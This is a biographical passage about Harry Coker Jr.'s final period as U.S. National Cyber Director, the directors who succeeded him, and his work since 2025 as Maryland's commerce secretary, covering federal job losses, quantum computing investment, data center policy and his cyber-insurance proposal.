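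Trump amended the order in June 2025 instead of revoking it. His changes reduced federal agencies' role in shaping the nation's cybersecurity and gave the private sector more influence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration*. In the AI section, he removed the energy pilot and the Pentagon program but kept provisions for tracking AI flaws and sharing data with researchers.

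### Parting advice and judgments of the office

At FDD, Coker gave his most pointed advice to the next administration: "It's good to give budget guidance. We need to give budget direction." He accepted that the deficit had to come down, but thought agencies could put cybersecurity first within their existing budgets. He described an agency security chief who took Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order to the head of the agency and asked whether the agency would fund the nation's priority. Coker said the order had made a difference and credited the NSC with it.

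He also wanted ONCD to do more to plan for and respond to attacks. The law had given the director a leading role in this from the start, but the office had almost no staff in 2021, and the NSC had taken on much of the work. By January 2025 ONCD had nearly filled its 85 positions. Montgomery thought the NSC's cyber staff should now return to offensive operations, international matters and the most serious incidents.

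In February 2024, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the strategy and its first implementation plan lacked measures of results and estimates of cost. An agency could finish an initiative on time without anyone knowing whether it had made systems safer. Coker had been in office for only seven weeks and had inherited both documents, though he had praised them at his hearing for being measurable.

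Other critics have focused on the office's design. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy recommended dividing responsibility more clearly between the director and other senior cyber officials, and making the director the government's lead public voice on cybersecurity. CSC 2.0 (2026), the successor project to the Solarium Commission, judged ONCD good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy. But the office still could not enforce decisions or align cyber spending across departments, which was Coker's complaint too. Although Coker and Montgomery, who directs CSC 2.0, both had reason to want a stronger office, the limits they describe are clear in the law.

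### Successors

Coker left when Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and the post had no confirmed holder until August, when Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee official, became the third director. Cairncross had told senators he had no technical background in cybersecurity, but Chris Inglis, the first director, endorsed him.

In 2026 new AI models with strong hacking abilities tested the office. According to Frazier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than Cairncross, pushed for a stronger federal response. Trump withdrew a draft executive order on the matter hours before he was due to sign it, without warning Bessent or Cairncross. Frazier doubted that ONCD was doing the coordination Congress created it to do, and attributed this partly to the same weak authority that Coker had.

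Cairncross's departure became public on November 19, 2026. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cited reports that the Trump aide Stephen Miller had pushed to remove Cairncross because he lacked the credentials.

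Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director, and within days decided to nominate her for the permanent post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting director while she awaited confirmation, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Trump had sent her nomination to the Senate by December 1, according to *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (Webindia123, 2026).

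## Maryland Secretary of Commerce, from 2025

### Appointment

Governor Wes Moore named Coker Maryland's secretary of commerce on January 24, 2025, four days after Coker left office as National Cyber Director, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce (2025). Coker became acting secretary on February 5 and has been secretary since February 28, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Department of Commerce*. He replaced Kevin Anderson, who became Moore's senior adviser on economic development.

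The department tries to attract companies to Maryland and to keep and expand those already there. It offers them loans, grants and tax credits and promotes their products abroad. It also supports tourism, the arts and film production, which the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Department of Commerce* calls major economic generators. Companies also care about taxes, roads and permits, which the legislature, other departments and the counties mostly control. Coker chairs a subcabinet on economic competitiveness, whose members include the heads of the transportation and planning departments, the state's development corporations and its university system.

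Coker had worked in venture capital but had never run an economic development agency. Governor Wes Moore wanted him for his knowledge of the industries the state hoped to attract. Moore said Coker had worked "on the leading edge of the very sectors Maryland stands to win" in his office's *Governor Moore Names Harry Coker, Jr. as Maryland Department of Commerce Secretary* (2025). Pamela Wood of The Baltimore Banner noted that Moore often said Maryland should be the nation's "cyber capital". The state already had a good claim to the title, since the NSA and Cyber Command are both based there, at Fort Meade.

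Coker said his work in cyber and intelligence had taught him how much national security depends on a competitive economy, innovation and a skilled workforce, according to Megan Sayles of the AFRO, a Baltimore newspaper.

### An economy built on federal work

Maryland depends on the federal government far more than most states do. In 2022, federal contracts with Maryland businesses totaled $42 billion, or 10 percent of the state's economy, according to state comptroller figures in Southern Maryland Realtors' *Maryland Comptroller Releases State Of The Economy Report* (2024). The federal government accounted for 5.7 percent of jobs in the state, compared with 1.9 percent nationally. Many Marylanders also commute to federal jobs in Washington and Virginia.

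The Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce as Coker took over. Maryland had lost 25,300 federal civilian jobs since the start of the administration, according to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Maryland employment falls by 700 jobs in December 2025* (2026). About 10,300 of those losses came in October and November 2025, after employees who had accepted the government's resignation offer left their jobs. By November, Maryland had lost more federal jobs than any other state, according to the department's *New Employment Data Reveal Trump Firings Have Cost Maryland* (2026).

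Coker gave an earlier count in September 2025. According to the Salisbury Area Chamber of Commerce (2025), he told business people in Salisbury, on the Eastern Shore, that Maryland had lost 12,000 federal jobs and over $2.7 billion in payroll. That is about $225,000 per job, more than almost any federal employee earns, so the payroll figure probably included something besides salaries or covered more than one year.

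He has also pointed to losses that the federal job count leaves out. Consulting, engineering and logistics firms lost work when the agencies they served shrank, and people without paychecks spent less on groceries, vacations and movies.

Coker blamed Maryland as well as Washington. In November 2025 he said that the state had been "blessed with fabulous federal facilities for generations" and that "we became complacent". The Baltimore Banner's *People are losing their jobs. Why is Maryland’s top commerce official optimistic* (2025) took this as criticism of previous state administrations.

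### Lighthouse industries and private money

Before Coker arrived, the department under Anderson had drawn up the main answer to this dependence, a ten-year strategy called "Winning the Decade" that focuses on information technology, life sciences, and aerospace and defense. The administration calls its priority sectors "lighthouse industries", a term it sometimes uses for these three broad fields and sometimes for a narrower specialty within each.

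Business View Magazine's *A Thriving and Diversified Economy* lists quantum computing, AI and cybersecurity as the specialties in information technology. In life sciences, it lists computational health, which uses large-scale data analysis to develop drugs and tailor treatment to individual patients. In aerospace and defense, it lists positioning, navigation and timing, the technology that drones and driverless vehicles use to determine their location.

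Coker thought quantum was well ahead of the other two. Maryland had a quantum center in the Discovery District, next to the University of Maryland in College Park, but had not chosen a center for computational health. In November 2025 he said it should be Montgomery County, which has the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and more than 350 life sciences companies.

Before the visit, Coker had toured the state and asked about each county's economic prospects. He told Technical.ly, a news site that covers local technology business, that he wanted an economy able to "weather the headwinds coming from Washington or wherever else". In Harford County he learned that the community college had met with staff at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army base, and built a curriculum around the skills they needed. He wanted more partnerships like this. He also said the job had taught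 him that tourism brings a significant and almost immediate return.

Coker has emphasized attracting private investors. In the Maryland Department of Commerce's *FY25 Commerce Annual Report* (2025), he said that "public capital is not what it used to be" and called the shift to seeking private money the department's most important step under him. In July 2025 the department appointed a former Wall Street lawyer to bring in venture capital and private equity. He also went on a trade mission to Britain and Ireland, and planned others to Canada and the Middle East.

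Coker cited $6 billion in private investment over two and a half years as evidence of investor interest, though he had been in office for only the last few months of that period. Less than a year after the strategy was published, he also said it needed a second phase to account for tariffs and federal job cuts.

### The quantum program

Maryland's largest bet is on quantum computers, which could in theory do some calculations that are impractical for ordinary computers. In January 2025, before Coker took office, Moore launched an initiative with the University of Maryland and IonQ, a quantum computing company in College Park, to attract more than $1 billion in investment. The state committed $42.5 million in the first year, including $10 million toward a new IonQ headquarters.

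On April 28, 2025, Moore signed an agreement with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to set up a testing center at the university. DARPA wants to find out whether any quantum computer design can become useful to industry by 2033. Companies submit their plans and machines, and an independent team checks whether they are likely to work. The center, which gives that team another place to test them, belongs to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a university laboratory that does research for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

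DARPA (2025) said that its agreement with Maryland did not require any particular level of funding, although the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Announces New Partnership with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* said the deal would "unlock" up to $100 million in federal funds. Each side would contribute up to $100 million over four years, depending on results. DARPA had made a similar agreement with Illinois in 2024 and was open to others.

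The clearest result so far is a DARPA contract for ARLIS worth up to $34.8 million over four and a half years, which the laboratory announced in *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract*. ARLIS researchers will test quantum computers and work with a company on uses for them, such as modeling molecules. ARLIS said the work supports the new center's goals but did not say whether the contract counts toward the $100 million.

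Neither the state nor DARPA promised a specific number of jobs or mentioned Coker when they announced the agreement. Coker cited the center as a success for the lighthouse strategy, along with a Microsoft quantum research center planned for the same district, but Governor Moore led the negotiations in public. Moore proposed another $74 million for quantum in the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026. The budget he signed included roughly $54 million, according to the consulting firm Strategic Partnerships.

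### Factories and a concert venue

The department's deals are usually smaller and come with a number of jobs. One helped BlueHalo, now part of AV, open a plant in Montgomery County that develops and makes defense technology. The state provided a $1 million conditional loan and a $50,000 training grant, and the county added $100,000. Coker welcomed the plant's 200 new jobs when it opened, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore, but the project had begun under Anderson.

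In a later project, JD Fields, a Houston company, is building a factory for steel piles at Sparrows Point, the site of a former steel mill near Baltimore. The factory is supposed to create 150 jobs and start operating in early 2027. The department was working on another $1 million conditional loan, and the company could claim up to $750,000 in tax credits, depending on how many people it hires.

Coker has been most enthusiastic about a concert and entertainment venue planned for National Harbor, just outside Washington. Moore announced in January 2026 that Sphere Entertainment would build it as a smaller version of its Las Vegas Sphere. In an interview with Capital News Service (2026), Coker said he expected the venue to open within four years and imagined air travelers seeing it on the hilltop as they landed. He cited an analysis that estimated it would bring the state and the surrounding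 area $1.5 billion a year. He did not say who had done the analysis, or how much of that money people would otherwise have spent elsewhere in Maryland.

### Criticism of the state's economic record

Maryland's economy was growing slowly well before the federal cuts. In early 2024 the comptroller's office reported that the state's economy had grown by a total of 1.6 percent since 2016, compared with 11.2 percent in neighboring Virginia, according to WMAL's *Maryland’s first-of-its-kind economic report finds mixed signals*. A Chamber of Commerce report ranked Maryland 49th in job growth for 2024. The state also had a budget deficit of about $3 billion when Coker took over.

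The department replied that its programs work, saying they supported 24,000 jobs in fiscal year 2025 and 55,800 since fiscal year 2023. But according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore, only nine of the programs track the jobs that companies create or keep, and the department estimates the rest, including jobs at suppliers and in shops where the new workers spend their pay. Companies might also have created some of the jobs without state help. Coker started more than halfway through fiscal year 2025.

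Coker conceded in the annual report that "we know we're not perfect", and said business leaders wanted the state to keep investing in economic development. But Moore's proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut the department's budget by 6.7 percent, to $283.2 million, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). In testimony that March, the Maryland Department of Commerce (2026) gave a lower total of $267.2 million but defended the budget, saying it would let the department keep making Maryland more competitive. After the legislative session, Coker said the biggest win was the lack of tax increases.

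Moore had also proposed changes to the department's programs in January 2026. His bill would extend a grant program for infrastructure in high-growth industries to 2030 and move it to a state development corporation to speed up applications, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026).

Job figures from early 2026 were somewhat better. Private employment in Maryland grew 0.24 percent in January and February combined, compared with 0.04 percent nationally, and unemployment was 4.3 percent, just below the national rate. Two months are too few to show that the strategy is working, particularly since a gain in January came partly from seasonal layoffs being delayed until February.

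### Data centers

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, bring in tax revenue but use a lot of electricity. When Capital News Service asked Coker in spring 2026 how he weighed the two, he said data centers bring construction jobs and widen the tax base, which reduces the need to raise taxes.

He then repeated conditions Moore had set in a speech that January. Data centers should hire Marylanders, bring their own energy and not raise residents' electricity rates. He said the state was also looking at traffic and other local concerns. "We are not saying no to data centers," he said, but "Yes and this is what needs to happen."

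On September 23, 2026, Moore signed an executive order setting rules for data center development. He also said he would work with the legislature to repeal a 2020 law that exempts data centers from sales tax (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). The exemption covers purchases such as servers, which data centers buy in large numbers and replace every few years.

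The order is consistent with Coker's earlier conditional support for data centers. Repealing the exemption, which he had not mentioned in the interview, would be a bigger change. Data centers would pay more tax, and he had cited tax revenue as a reason for wanting them, but some companies could decide to build in another state instead. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, offers a similar exemption.

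### AI and cybersecurity since leaving Washington

As secretary, Coker has talked about AI mainly as an industry for Maryland to develop. He told Technical.ly that the department was urging the state's colleges and universities to focus more on "quantum, AI and cyber". In spring 2025, he and Lieutenant Governor Aruna Miller led a state delegation to RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity conference in San Francisco, where they met the AI chipmaker Nvidia and promoted Maryland security companies.

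The department has also continued the kind of training he promoted at ONCD. It supported a $1.8 million program to give all 16 of Maryland's community colleges a cyber range, a closed network where students can practice stopping attacks without endangering real systems.

Coker's most detailed statement on cybersecurity since leaving the White House is *U.S. Cyber Defense Starts with Defining Standards and Driving Collaboration*, a 2025 opinion essay that the national security news site The Cipher Brief lists under his name. It proposes that the government, insurers, technology companies and infrastructure operators use insurers' data from past attacks to agree on minimum security standards for each sector. A water utility, for example, would have to check itself against the standard continuously and report the results to the government. If it fell short, it could not get cyber insurance.

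This is tougher than his approach in office, when he worked mostly on making existing rules consistent. Small utilities with the least money would be the most likely to fail, and would then have no insurance either. To address this problem, the essay proposes federal grants for operators with little money, with the government acting as "cyber insurer of last resort". It does not estimate the cost or discuss AI.

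Coker also sits on the Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet, the Maryland Cybersecurity Council and the Maryland Cybersecurity Coordinating Council. He has dozens of other seats, including one on a committee that advises a fund for animal waste technology, so these three are weak evidence that he has a personal role in AI or cyber policy.

### Present position

Moore began replacing cabinet members in November 2026, ahead of his second term. Three secretaries left on November 6 (Wood, 2026, *3 cabinet secretaries depart Gov. Moore’s team*), and the departures of two more became public on November 12. Coker was not among the five and appears to have still been secretary in early December 2026.
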